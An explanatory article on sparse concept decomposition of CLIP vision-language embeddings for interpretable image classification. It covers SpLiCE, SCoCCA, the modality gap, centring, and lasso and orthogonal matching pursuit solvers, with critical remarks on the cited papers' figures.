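# Sparse concept decomposition of vision-language embeddings for image classification

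## Images and words in one vector space

Sparse concept decomposition makes the input to an image classifier readable. It starts from a vision-language model, a pair of neural networks that turn images and texts into vectors in one shared space. It then rewrites an image's vector as a short weighted list of words and phrases, plus a remainder that the list doesn't account for. For a photograph of a ginger cat, the list might include "orange fur" and "stripes", each with a weight. A simple classifier predicts the class from the weights. People can check the list against the picture, which they cannot do with the original vector. Some researchers also hope that a classifier confined to relevant phrases will be harder to mislead.

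### How CLIP places images and texts

Most of this work uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. Nobody labelled the images for the purpose. To cover a broad range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. They started the query list with every word that occurred at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

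CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each one outputs a vector of the same length, called an embedding, and the image's embedding is x from here on. To compare two embeddings a and b, CLIP uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the similarity is the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

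Each training batch contains N = 32,768 image-text pairs. The program computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives an N × N table. The N diagonal entries are the true pairs, and the other N² − N are mismatches. The loss function treats each row as a multiple-choice question about which text came with the image, and each column as one about which image came with the text. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of true pairs and lower those of mismatches. Radford and colleagues first tried predicting captions word for word, but this was slow. Matching whole texts to images was about four times as efficient as predicting even an unordered bag of the caption's words.

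This objective rewards encoding anything that helps pick the right caption out of 32,768. An embedding can therefore include the setting, the lighting or the writing on a sign as well as the main object, and all of that is in the vector a classifier uses.

### Two ways to classify, and what neither explains

Zero-shot classification needs no labelled images. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}", embeds the sentences, and picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to x. The template matters because a single word can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, uses "crane" for both the construction machine and the bird. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a well-known image network, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled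 examples.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled embeddings while the encoder stays fixed. For each class, it learns a weight vector w and scores an embedding x as w · x plus a constant, then predicts the class with the highest score. Training a probe on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there to 85.4%, but Radford and colleagues found that its average accuracy on seven other natural-image datasets fell slightly. Some of what a probe gains from a labelled dataset may be specific to that dataset.

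Neither classifier gives a usable reason for its answer. A CLIP embedding has 512 or 768 numbers, depending on the version, and a probe's score for "cat" is a sum of that many products, none of which has a name. Applying the same rotation to every image and text embedding changes the individual numbers but preserves all the cosine similarities, and with them the training loss and the zero-shot predictions. The training objective therefore gives no reason for any individual coordinate to have a particular meaning. Zero-shot classification does show that x lies nearest to the sentence about a cat, but not whether that is because of the fur, the sofa or a caption in the photograph.

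### One photograph as a sum of concepts

Texts have embeddings in the same space, and texts do have readable meanings. That suggests describing x by means of them. Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal, in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*, illustrate the idea with a photograph of a cat, whose embedding they write as a sparse combination of the embeddings of phrases such as "orange fur" and "stripes", plus noise. In symbols,

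x = Dz + r

D is the dictionary, a matrix with one column for each available concept, where a concept is a word or short phrase that a person can check against an image. Each column is an atom: the text embedding of "orange fur" is one atom, that of "wheels" another. The vector z is the sparse code. It holds one weight per concept, and nearly all of the weights are zero. For the cat, suppose that "orange fur" gets 0.4, "stripes" 0.3 and "sofa" 0.1, while "wheels", "beak" and thousands of others get nothing. The three concepts with non-zero weights form the support, and the sparsity level is 3. Multiplying out gives the reconstruction,

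Dz = 0.4 d(orange fur) + 0.3 d(stripes) + 0.1 d(sofa)

where d(·) stands for the atom of the phrase in brackets. The residual r = x − Dz is whatever remains of the embedding.

Every code z satisfies this equation for some residual r, so the equation alone does not determine z. Requiring a small residual is not enough either. A dictionary usually has far more atoms than the embedding has coordinates (15,000 against 512 in one case below), so there are typically infinitely many codes that leave no residual, most of them meaningless and with many non-zero weights. The methods therefore look for a code with few non-zero weights that still brings Dz close to x, usually with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) or the lasso.

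Decomposing an image embedding into concepts assumes that the embedding behaves like a sum. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. They placed two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas, embedded the composite, and found the weighted sum of the two separate embeddings that came closest to it. On ImageNet pictures, the weights were nearly even, averaging 0.48 and 0.45, and the sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the composite's true embedding. For pairs of captions joined end to end, the similarity was higher, at 0.88. The space is therefore roughly additive, but the sum of the two images' embeddings accounts for only about 58% of the squared length of the composite's embedding (0.76² ≈ 0.58). Two pictures side by side are also an easier case than two attributes of the same animal, such as "orange"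 and "fur". In addition, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, and this modality gap has to be corrected before text embeddings can represent parts of an image.

With that correction, Bhalla and colleagues obtained codes of 7 to 20 concepts for sample photographs. Most of the concepts describe the scene well, but some are less expected, such as the words on a sign, "macro shot" for a close-up, and "blackandwhite bw" for a black-and-white picture.

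A classifier can use the result in two ways. Chattopadhyay and colleagues train a linear classifier on z, so the score for "cat" is still a sum of products, but it has fewer terms, and each term belongs to a phrase. Bhalla and colleagues also rebuild an embedding from the concepts and run ordinary zero-shot classification on it. In both cases, the classifier no longer uses r.

### Why so few concepts

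Shorter lists of concepts are easier to read, and Bhalla and colleagues recommend roughly 10 to 30 concepts per image. They cite linguistics research in which people describe an object with up to 20 properties, and a study they interpret as showing that users best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

That study, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), provides weaker evidence for the figure than the citation suggests. The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, showed them images with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and asked them to judge whether each concept was present. With 8 concepts, participants spotted 71.7% of those in the image, compared with 61.0% for 16 and 56.8% for 32, while the median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. Scores varied widely between participants, with standard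 deviations of 25 to 29 points. The rate at which they correctly guessed the model's prediction hardly changed (64.8%, 63.2% and 63.6%).

The limit of 32 comes from a separate question about preference. Ramaswamy and colleagues offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts and told participants how often each kind agreed with the model. Of the participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, with 16 the most popular, and 6% chose 64. Nobody had to recognise concepts from a list longer than 32, so the study did not find a point at which understanding breaks down. Participants had to rule concepts out as well as in, whereas a sparse code lists only the concepts it uses and is probably easier to read. A few dozen concepts at most is a sensible rule of thumb, and the recognition figures are a reason to stay well below that.

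### Scoring concepts alone or together

The concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, is an older way to get the same kind of explanation. It first predicts a score for every concept in a fixed set, then predicts the class from those scores alone, typically with a linear classifier whose coefficients show how much each concept counts. The version for bird species that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined has 112 concepts. Training the concept predictors requires images labelled for each concept, and Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, say this is why the approach does not scale. Later variants avoid this requirement by using a large language model to list concepts suited to each task, and some use CLIP's similarities as the scores.

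A sparse decomposition fits the concepts to the embedding jointly, whereas a bottleneck built on similarities scores each concept separately. Suppose, as an invented example, that the cat's embedding x has a similarity of 0.7 with "striped fur" and 0.42 with "zebra", and that the two atoms have a similarity of 0.6 with each other. Scored separately, "zebra" looks like a fairly good match. But a least-squares fit of both atoms to x gives "striped fur" a weight of 0.7 and "zebra" a weight of exactly 0, because the embedding's similarity to "zebra" comes entirely from its similarity to "striped fur" (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42).

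Deleting "striped fur" from the dictionary raises the weight of "zebra" from zero to 0.42, even though the photograph is the same. A weight in z, and therefore the explanation it provides, always depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary. A concept can have zero weight because another concept already represents the same content, or a positive weight because the dictionary lacks a better match.

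### Two kinds of attack

Some work on these classifiers studies deliberate attacks. A semantic attack is meant to cause a wrong prediction by changing meaningful image content that is irrelevant to the true class. *SSCD*, by Nguyen, Thaker and colleagues, gives the example of adding snow to a picture that should be classified as a dog. A bounded pixel attack has the same purpose but changes pixel values, and keeps the change under a small fixed limit. Clean accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on attacked ones.

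### A short chronology

The mathematics of sparse decomposition is much older than CLIP. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad published orthogonal matching pursuit in 1993 as a way to decompose signals into wavelets. In 1996 and 1997, Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to natural images and related the resulting codes to cells in the visual cortex. They learned their atoms from image data, and the atoms had no names. CLIP made named atoms possible in 2021 because its text encoder can turn any phrase into a candidate atom.

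Chattopadhyay and colleagues used this in 2023 with IP-OMP, a variant of matching pursuit that they ran on dictionaries of CLIP text embeddings. In 2024, SpLiCE replaced the task-specific concept list with one large general vocabulary and allowed only positive weights, because "tiger" has no obvious opposite that a negative weight could represent. The hierarchical pursuit of Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, from 2026, searches for concepts that form a path down a tree, such as animal, mammal, cat. SSCD (Sparse Semantic Concept Defense), also from 2026, uses the decomposition to defend against semantic attacks. It restricts the dictionary to concepts relevant to the task and leaves everything else to the residual, which its classifier does not use.

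## Choosing the concepts and aligning them with images

A code can only contain concepts that are in the dictionary, and a concept is only useful if its text embedding can represent part of an image embedding. Bhalla and colleagues began the design of SpLiCE by setting out conditions under which a short list of words reproduces an image embedding exactly.

### When an exact decomposition exists

They describe a scene with two vectors. The first, ω, has one entry for each of k concepts and records how much of that concept is present, so no entry is negative. The second, ε, holds everything else, such as the camera's orientation and the lighting in a photograph, or an arbitrary choice between synonyms in a caption. Together, ω and ε determine an image, and they also determine a text. CLIP then embeds both. Four conditions describe how the scenes and the encoders have to behave:

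1. Few concepts: every scene contains at most α concepts, where α is much smaller than k.
2. No other detail: changing ε while keeping ω the same leaves the embedding unchanged.
3. Linearity: the embedding is a linear function of ω, so the contributions of different concepts add up.
4. Alignment: an image and a text with the same ω have the same embedding.

The proof also uses a fifth condition, which the published paper cites but doesn't list. Bhalla and colleagues stated in their first draft that a scene consisting of a single concept corresponds, as text, to the one word for that concept. For example, a scene containing only "cat" becomes the text "cat".

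The argument takes only a few lines. Let eᵢ be the scene that contains one unit of concept i and nothing else. Any ω is then the sum ω₁e₁ + … + ωₖeₖ. Let F(ω) be the embedding of an image with concepts ω, which is well defined because ε makes no difference. Linearity gives

x = F(ω) = ω₁F(e₁) + … + ωₖF(eₖ)

This expression already writes x as a weighted sum of embeddings of single-concept images, with at most α non-zero weights. Alignment allows text embeddings to replace these image embeddings. The fifth condition makes each text a single word, so F(eᵢ) is the atom for concept i. The result is x = Dz, with z = ω and a residual of zero. The weights are non-negative because they represent amounts of concepts, which cannot be negative.

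The proof shows that a readable code exists, but not that it is unique or that an algorithm will find it. Those depend on how similar the atoms are to one another. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the proof's conditions hold exactly, and two of the conditions clearly don't. CLIP's embeddings all have length 1, but doubling every entry of ω would double the output of a linear function, so linearity can hold at best for an embedding's direction. The requirement that CLIP ignore other detail conflicts with SpLiCE's sample codes, which include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw". These describe the camera and the lighting, which ε is supposed to hold. Counting them as concepts would remove this conflict, but then the boundary between ω and ε would depend on which words are in the dictionary.

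### Testing whether embeddings add up

Bhalla and colleagues regard linearity as the most critical condition. It is close to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that many of the concepts a model has learned correspond to directions in its embedding space. They checked it with the composite-image experiment from the previous section, on three image datasets.

The results hardly differed between datasets. MIT States, a collection of objects in various conditions, gave the same averages as ImageNet, with weights of 0.48 and 0.45 and a cosine similarity of 0.76. The weights were 0.45 and 0.42 and the similarity 0.75 for CIFAR100, a set of very small pictures in 100 classes. The weights were less even for joined captions, at 0.59 and 0.47.

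CLIP embeddings of unrelated images aren't at right angles to each other, so a similarity of 0.76 needs a baseline. Bhalla and colleagues report an average similarity of about 0.3 between images in MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with human-written captions. If three unrelated images each had a similarity of 0.3 to the other two, the best weighted sum of the first two would reach a cosine of only 0.37 with the third, with weights of 0.23. The composites score far higher because their embeddings combine the content of both pictures, in roughly equal parts.

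But the linearity condition is about concepts, and whole pictures are an easier case. The experiment also compares images only with images and texts only with texts, so it provides no evidence that a word can represent part of a picture. The first caption gets the larger weight on average, which hints at one way CLIP isn't additive, since order doesn't affect a sum. This evidence is weak because the weights vary a good deal from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

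However, the problem may be smaller than the shortfall from a perfect score suggests. Fitting a picture into a quarter of a canvas and surrounding it with blank space changes its appearance, and the embeddings of the separate pictures don't include that change. Bhalla and colleagues fairly describe the experiment as a sanity check in a toy setting, and its result makes it reasonable to try modeling an embedding as a sum of concepts.

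### Words from captions or from a language model

SpLiCE takes its concepts from the captions of LAION-400m, a public collection of image-text pairs that developers have used to train most versions of CLIP. The aim is to cover every concept CLIP could have learned, whatever the task. Bhalla and colleagues first removed pornographic and other unsafe samples. They then collected frequent single words and two-word phrases, and pruned them until no two concepts had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped any phrase whose embedding had a similarity above 0.9 with the average of its two words' embeddings, since such a phrase adds almost nothing. Of the rest, they kept the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common phrases. The first draft used only single words, so it had no atom for a concept such as "birthday party".

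The main alternative is to generate the list of concepts with a large language model. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use such a list in IP-OMP, their matching-pursuit method, as do Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues in the label-free concept bottleneck model they introduced in 2023. For a bird classifier, the list might include "a hooked beak" and "webbed feet". The concepts are specific to the task, and their descriptions can be longer than SpLiCE's two-word limit. However, generating the list requires class names, so this approach can't be used to explore a collection of unlabelled images, and each new task requires a new list.

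Each source has its own biases, and web captions contain a lot of commercial text. In Bhalla and colleagues' published sample codes, the top concept for a photograph of a knife stuck in an orange is "vitamin c". Another is "food background", which reads like a stock-photo caption. For ImageNet's face powder class, one of the most common concepts is "benefit", the name of a cosmetics brand that appears in the pictures. The kimono class gets "doll", although all the photographs show real people. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from.

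A language model lists the concepts it associates with a class, which may not be the ones that appear in the dataset. Nearly half of the monarch butterflies in ImageNet's validation set appear with purple flowers, and SpLiCE's codes for the class include "lilac flowers". A language model asked to describe a monarch would probably list orange wings and black veins. A dictionary built from that answer would have no atom for the flowers, so a user would not discover that a classifier could be relying on them.

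Some synonyms remain after pruning because the limit of 0.9 removes only near-duplicates. The sample codes still contain both "red umbrella" (0.07) and "umbrella" (0.06), and both "oranges" (0.08) and "fresh orange" (0.06). The fit divides one object's weight between two entries, so each entry understates the object's importance and a reader has to add the two weights. A sparsity level of 10 may therefore cover only six or seven distinct ideas.

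Synonyms cause a different problem when a method scores each concept separately. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, note that the similarities then drift towards uniformly positive values, so the method detects far too many concepts. They add a small trained network that lowers the scores of irrelevant concepts. Like Bhalla and colleagues, they collect their vocabulary from captions, because this approach is simple and works at scale.

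Two-word phrases are also too short for some names. Many ImageNet classes are animals such as the red-breasted merganser and the American Staffordshire terrier, which don't appear among frequent caption phrases. Bhalla and colleagues found that adding the class names to the dictionary significantly raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. But it also makes the explanation less useful, because a code that contains "red-breasted merganser" repeats the class without identifying the visible features that support it. SpLiCE can sometimes combine shorter concepts instead. It describes the curly-coated retriever as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which fits a black retriever with curly fur.

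The choice of captions seems to matter less than the number of words. Bhalla and colleagues built a second vocabulary from MSCOCO's captions in the same way and tested both on CIFAR100. With 10,000 words each, the two vocabularies had almost the same zero-shot accuracy, and their reconstructions matched the original embeddings almost equally closely. Cutting either vocabulary to 5,000 words lowered the accuracy but not the match. However, two equally accurate vocabularies can still give different explanations for the same image.

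A fixed vocabulary can also limit the reconstruction, however good the fitting algorithm is. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) find that a mismatch between the predefined concepts and the directions that underlie the embeddings can itself produce reconstruction error. They instead start with the main directions of variation in a set of image embeddings, rotate them so that each image loads heavily on only a few, and then name each direction with the text descriptions that match it best. This reduces the error, but a name chosen afterwards may fit its direction only loosely, whereas each atom in SpLiCE is the embedding of its own name.

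### Why words and pictures don't line up

The alignment condition fails. In MSCOCO, the average similarity is about 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but close to zero between an image and a caption. Image and text embeddings therefore occupy separate narrow cones, a separation called the modality gap.

The averages also show how large the gap is. For a large set of unit vectors, the average pairwise similarity is roughly the squared length of their mean. An average of 0.3 therefore implies that about 30% of the squared length of a typical image embedding comes from a component that all images share. Texts have a shared component of about the same size. The near-zero similarity between image and text embeddings implies that these two components are roughly at right angles.

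To see the effect on a decomposition, take an idealised photograph of a cat whose content matches the word "cat" perfectly:

x = 0.55 m(image) + 0.84 c

d(cat) = 0.55 m(text) + 0.84 c

Here m(image) and m(text) are the directions of the two shared components, c is the content, and all three are mutually orthogonal unit vectors. The cosine similarity of x and d(cat) is only about 0.7 (0.84²). The best weight for "cat" is therefore 0.7, which leaves about half of the squared length of x unexplained (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), even though the word describes the picture completely.

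Adding more words doesn't help if the weights can't be negative. Every atom adds some m(text) in proportion to its weight, and x doesn't contain m(text). Negative weights could cancel it. With thousands of atoms in a space of 512 dimensions, they could also reproduce m(image) or almost any other vector. But the code would then consist largely of words unrelated to the picture, subtracted from one another to correct a difference between the image and text encoders.

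### SpLiCE's repair, step by step

SpLiCE removes the shared components before it fits anything:

1. Average the embeddings of MSCOCO's training images to get the image mean, μ(image), and average the embeddings of all concepts in the vocabulary to get the concept mean, μ(concept).
2. Subtract μ(image) from the embedding of the new image and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Subtract μ(concept) from the embedding of each concept and rescale each result to length 1. These vectors are the columns of D.
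4. Find a sparse, non-negative code z for which Dz is close to the centred image embedding.
5. To get back an ordinary CLIP embedding, rescale Dz to length 1, add μ(image), and rescale again.

In the equation x = Dz + r, SpLiCE's x is thus the centred and rescaled embedding, and r is the part of that vector that the concepts don't capture. Only step 5 returns to CLIP's original space, which zero-shot classification needs because the class sentences are still embedded in that space. The paper describes the first rescaling of this step in its text but omits it from the formula. Without this rescaling, μ(image) would dominate the result, because the penalty that makes the code sparse also shortens Dz.

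For the idealised cat, steps 2 and 3 remove m(image) and m(text), so both vectors become c and a single weight of 1 reproduces the image vector exactly. Real embeddings don't align perfectly. Bhalla and colleagues found that, after centring, the average similarity was zero among images, among texts and between the two. This is nearly guaranteed for any vectors once their mean is subtracted, so it confirms that the centring worked but doesn't show that the embedding of "cat" now points in the same direction as the embeddings of cat pictures.

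Subtracting the image mean might also discard useful content. To check, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed μ(image) itself. With centred concepts, they obtained "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which relate to photographs in general and hardly describe any subject. They concluded that centring removes information about the modality and little else. This is plausible for everyday photographs like those in MSCOCO. X-rays or pencil drawings would have a different average, and subtracting MSCOCO's mean would leave part of their shared component in the embeddings to be decomposed into concepts.

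### Removing one design choice at a time

Bhalla and colleagues then ran an ablation study, changing three of their choices one at a time to measure the effect of each. They replaced the vocabulary with a list from a language model, allowed negative weights, and skipped the centring. Two of their three measures were zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR100 and the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed embeddings on the same dataset.

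The other measure, semantic relevance, compares SpLiCE's concepts with the words people used to describe the same image. Bhalla and colleagues took the captions in MSCOCO, removed words such as "the" and "of", and embedded each remaining word. They then computed the Hausdorff distance between the caption's words and the concepts in the code, which is the largest distance from any member of either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. A single unrelated concept can therefore make the distance large even when the other concepts match the caption well.

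| Change | Zero-shot accuracy | Match with original embedding | Semantic relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's concept list | Much worse | Much worse | No effect stated |
| Negative weights allowed | No effect stated | Slightly better | Worse |
| No centring | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Centring was the only choice that helped on every measure, as expected from the geometry of the two cones. The study changed one choice at a time, so it doesn't show whether centring would matter as much for a method that allows negative weights, such as IP-OMP.

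The result for the language model's list is harder to interpret. SpLiCE's dictionary is very large, and the experiment with MSCOCO's captions showed that reducing a vocabulary lowers zero-shot accuracy even when the source stays the same. Some of the loss may therefore come from the list having fewer concepts. A fairer test would use dictionaries of the same size.

Negative weights brought the reconstruction a little closer to the original but made the list worse as a description. Bhalla and colleagues explain that negative concepts are often things that aren't in the picture, which people rarely mention in captions. Subtracting "wet" also isn't equivalent to adding "dry", because antonyms don't point in opposite directions, which would give a cosine similarity close to −1. For 71 pairs of antonyms from MIT States, the average similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after. Adding "not"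 to a concept changes its embedding even less than replacing it with its antonym. The similarity between a concept and its negation was 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after. It would therefore be a mistake to include phrases such as "not striped" in a dictionary, because they would match striped animals quite well.

### Aligning the two sides by correlation

Centring gives the image and text embeddings the same mean but doesn't change the shapes of their distributions. Images may still vary a lot in a direction in which texts hardly vary. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) addresses this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936.

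CCA takes paired measurements, here the embeddings of images and their paired texts. It finds one direction in the image space and one in the text space such that the images' positions along the first correlate as strongly as possible with their texts' positions along the second. It then finds the most correlated pair of directions that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this step until it has k pairs.

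The solution needs no training, only matrix algebra. Let Σ(x) be the covariance matrix of the centred image embeddings, Σ(t) that of the centred text embeddings, and Σ(xt) the covariance between the two. The first step is to whiten both sides, which means stretching and squeezing each cloud until it varies equally in every direction. The covariance between the whitened images and the whitened texts is

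M = Σ(x)^(−1/2) Σ(xt) Σ(t)^(−1/2)

A singular value decomposition splits M into three factors, M = Q S Rᵀ. The columns of Q are the image directions in whitened space, the columns of R are the matching text directions, and the diagonal entries of S are the correlations, in descending order. Gordon and colleagues keep the first k columns of Q and undo the whitening to get their dictionary:

D = Σ(x)^(1/2) Q

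They also connect CCA with CLIP's training. One part of CLIP's loss rewards high similarity between true pairs, and the other spreads the embeddings out. On whitened embeddings, the first part is proportional to the quantity that CCA maximises, so CCA continues part of CLIP's training.

These atoms come from correlations, so they have no names. To name them, Gordon and colleagues take a labelled dataset, average the image embeddings of each class, and compute the similarity between each atom and each class average. They then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They used 500 randomly chosen ImageNet classes in their experiments, so each atom is named after a class such as "beagle". For a new image, they subtract the image mean and compute the weights with the lasso, allowing negative values.

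The comparison with SpLiCE covers two sizes of CLIP, the larger ViT-L/14 and the smaller ViT-B/32:

| Measure | SCoCCA, larger CLIP | SpLiCE, larger CLIP | SCoCCA, smaller CLIP | SpLiCE, smaller CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Cosine similarity with original embedding | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Relative squared error | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
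| Drop in class probability after deleting its concept | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Share of energy in the 10 largest weights | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Hoyer sparsity (0 = all weights equal, 1 = a single concept) | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

SCoCCA's reconstructions classify almost as well as the original embeddings, which score 0.75 and 0.63. SCoCCA beats SpLiCE by large margins, but several of them are due more to the set-up than to alignment.

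The reconstruction is close largely because the dictionary's 500 atoms span nearly all of the smaller CLIP's 512-dimensional embedding space. Almost any 500 independent directions could rebuild an embedding in that space if the code were free to use them all, even if the directions had nothing to do with text.

SpLiCE's reconstruction figures also look inconsistent with each other. For a single image, a cosine of 0.58 implies a relative squared error of at least 0.66 (1 − 0.58²), yet the reported average is 0.35. Perhaps the two measures treat the mean differently. SCoCCA's error on the larger CLIP is 0.04 in the paper's table but 0.02 in its text.

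SCoCCA's codes are also much less sparse than SpLiCE's. With the larger CLIP, ten concepts hold 89% of the energy in a SpLiCE code but only 30% in a SCoCCA code. Gordon and colleagues got their best accuracy when the lasso set about half of the weights to zero. With 500 atoms, that leaves around 250 concepts per image, roughly ten times the upper end of what a person can take in. Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE also recovers CLIP's zero-shot accuracy when allowed 512 concepts, so a comparison at equal sparsity would probably show a smaller gap.

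A dictionary with one atom per class has an advantage on the deletion test. Gordon and colleagues set the weight of the image's own class concept to zero, rebuild the embedding, and record how far a classifier's probability for that class falls. SCoCCA used labelled images to determine which atom belongs to "beagle", and deleting that atom removes most of the evidence for the class. When "beagle" is deleted in SpLiCE, related words such as "hound" and "puppy" remain. TCAV, an older method that learns each concept's direction from labelled examples, does slightly better than SCoCCA on this test (0.93 versus 0.79).

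The rotation method of Zhao and colleagues is a more informative comparison, because it also learns its atoms from image embeddings but doesn't use text to find them. On the larger CLIP, both methods have a Hoyer sparsity of 0.38, and SCoCCA's accuracy is 0.74 against 0.65 for the rotation method. On the smaller CLIP, SCoCCA's accuracy is 0.60 against 0.52, and its codes are sparser. Aligning the atoms with text therefore seems to add eight or nine percentage points of accuracy, much less than SCoCCA's lead of 23 to 26 points over SpLiCE.

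There is some evidence that the atoms work outside ImageNet. When Gordon and colleagues used them to search MSCOCO for "microwave", the top four pictures clearly showed one, whereas SpLiCE and the rotation method also returned views of whole kitchens. However, as explanations of a class, these atoms have the same weakness as the class names that Bhalla and colleagues added to SpLiCE's dictionary. A large weight on "beagle" is good evidence that CLIP has recognised a beagle, but it doesn't show whether CLIP relied on the ears, the coat or the lead.

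## Computing the sparse code

Once the dictionary is fixed and the embeddings are centred, the remaining task is to find z. Ideally, the code would use as few concepts as possible while still fitting the image embedding to a chosen accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues write this as

minimise ‖z‖₀ subject to cos(x, Dz) ≥ 1 − ε and z ≥ 0

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights and ε is the error the user will tolerate. Some tolerance is necessary, because almost no vector is exactly a sum of a few atoms. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, explains why: any k atoms span only a k-dimensional slice of the space, and a finite number of such slices fills none of its volume.

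The hard part is choosing the support. Once it is known, least squares gives the weights quickly, but a dictionary of 15,000 concepts has about 1.6 × 10³⁵ different sets of ten. The problem is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Tropp notes that this result concerns arbitrary dictionaries, and a particular dictionary can be much easier. If all the atoms were at right angles to one another, the best k concepts would be the k with the largest dot products with x. The atoms in concept dictionaries are far from orthogonal, so the methods in use find approximate answers. The lasso replaces the count of concepts with a quantity that is easier to minimise, and orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds the support one concept at a time.

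### The lasso

Bhalla and colleagues get from the exact problem to the lasso in three steps:

1. Replace the number of non-zero weights with ‖z‖₁, the sum of their absolute values, and turn the constraint into a trade-off: maximise cos(x, Dz) − λ‖z‖₁.
2. Replace the cosine with a distance. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos, so maximising the cosine is the same as minimising half the squared distance. Doubling everything turns the penalty into 2λ‖z‖₁.
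3. Stop rescaling Dz to length 1.

The result is SpLiCE's objective:

minimise ‖Dz − x‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁ subject to z ≥ 0

The third step changes the problem but makes the objective convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a standard solver can find the best value.

The number λ is a price on weight. Suppose a solver raises the weight of one atom d by a tiny amount δ. The squared error falls by about 2δ(d · r), and the penalty rises by 2λδ. The increase is therefore worthwhile only while d · r is greater than λ. At the solution,

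d · r = λ for every concept in the support

d · r ≤ λ for every other concept

Under these conditions, most weights are exactly zero because their concepts match the residual too weakly to offset the penalty. The other weights shrink because each stops growing while the residual still contains some of its concept. The lasso therefore usually understates how much of that concept the image contains.

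Users of the lasso choose the penalty λ, and the number of concepts depends on it. Bhalla and colleagues report that a λ of around 0.2 to 0.3 gave 5 to 20 concepts on most of their datasets. The same λ can produce many more concepts for one photograph than for another.

For their main experiments, they used the lasso solver in scikit-learn, a Python library, with its option for non-negative weights. For large collections, they also wrote a version that runs on a graphics processor. It uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into two easy parts. ADMM keeps two copies of the code. The copy p fits the image without regard to the penalty, while z obeys the penalty and the ban on negative weights. A third vector, u, accumulates the difference between them and pushes them together. All three start at zero, and each round has three updates:

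1. **Fit.** Find the p that fits the image well without moving far from z − u:
 p ← (2DᵀD + ρI)⁻¹ (2Dᵀx + ρ(z − u))
2. **Shrink.** Subtract a fixed amount from every weight and set any negative result to zero:
 z ← max(0, p + u − 2λ/ρ)
3. **Compare.** Add the remaining disagreement to the running total:
 u ← u + p − z

Here I is the identity matrix, and ρ controls how strongly the two copies are pulled together. Bhalla and colleagues set ρ to 5. The updates printed in their appendix contain two errors. The formula for p leaves out the image embedding, and the second update uses a threshold of λ/ρ, so the updates would solve the problem with half the stated penalty.

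The matrix inverse in the first update depends only on D and ρ, so a program can compute it once and reuse it for every image. Bhalla and colleagues processed images in batches of 1,024 and stopped when the difference between the two copies and the change in z from one round to the next were both within 0.0001. This took fewer than 1,000 rounds. On CIFAR100, zero-shot accuracy and the match with the original embeddings were about the same as with scikit-learn's solver.

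### Orthogonal matching pursuit

OMP needs no penalty. It starts with an empty support, so the residual is the whole embedding, r = x. The atoms all have length 1. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the dot product of every atom with the residual, and find the atom for which its absolute value is largest.
2. Add that atom to the support.
3. Refit the weights of all the concepts in the support by least squares, including those chosen earlier. If D(S) contains only the chosen atoms, their weights are (D(S)ᵀD(S))⁻¹D(S)ᵀx.
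4. Update the residual, r = x − Dz.

Nguyen and colleagues describe each round of the algorithm as a search for the concept that best explains what the current explanation leaves out. The algorithm stops when the support reaches a chosen size or the residual is small enough.

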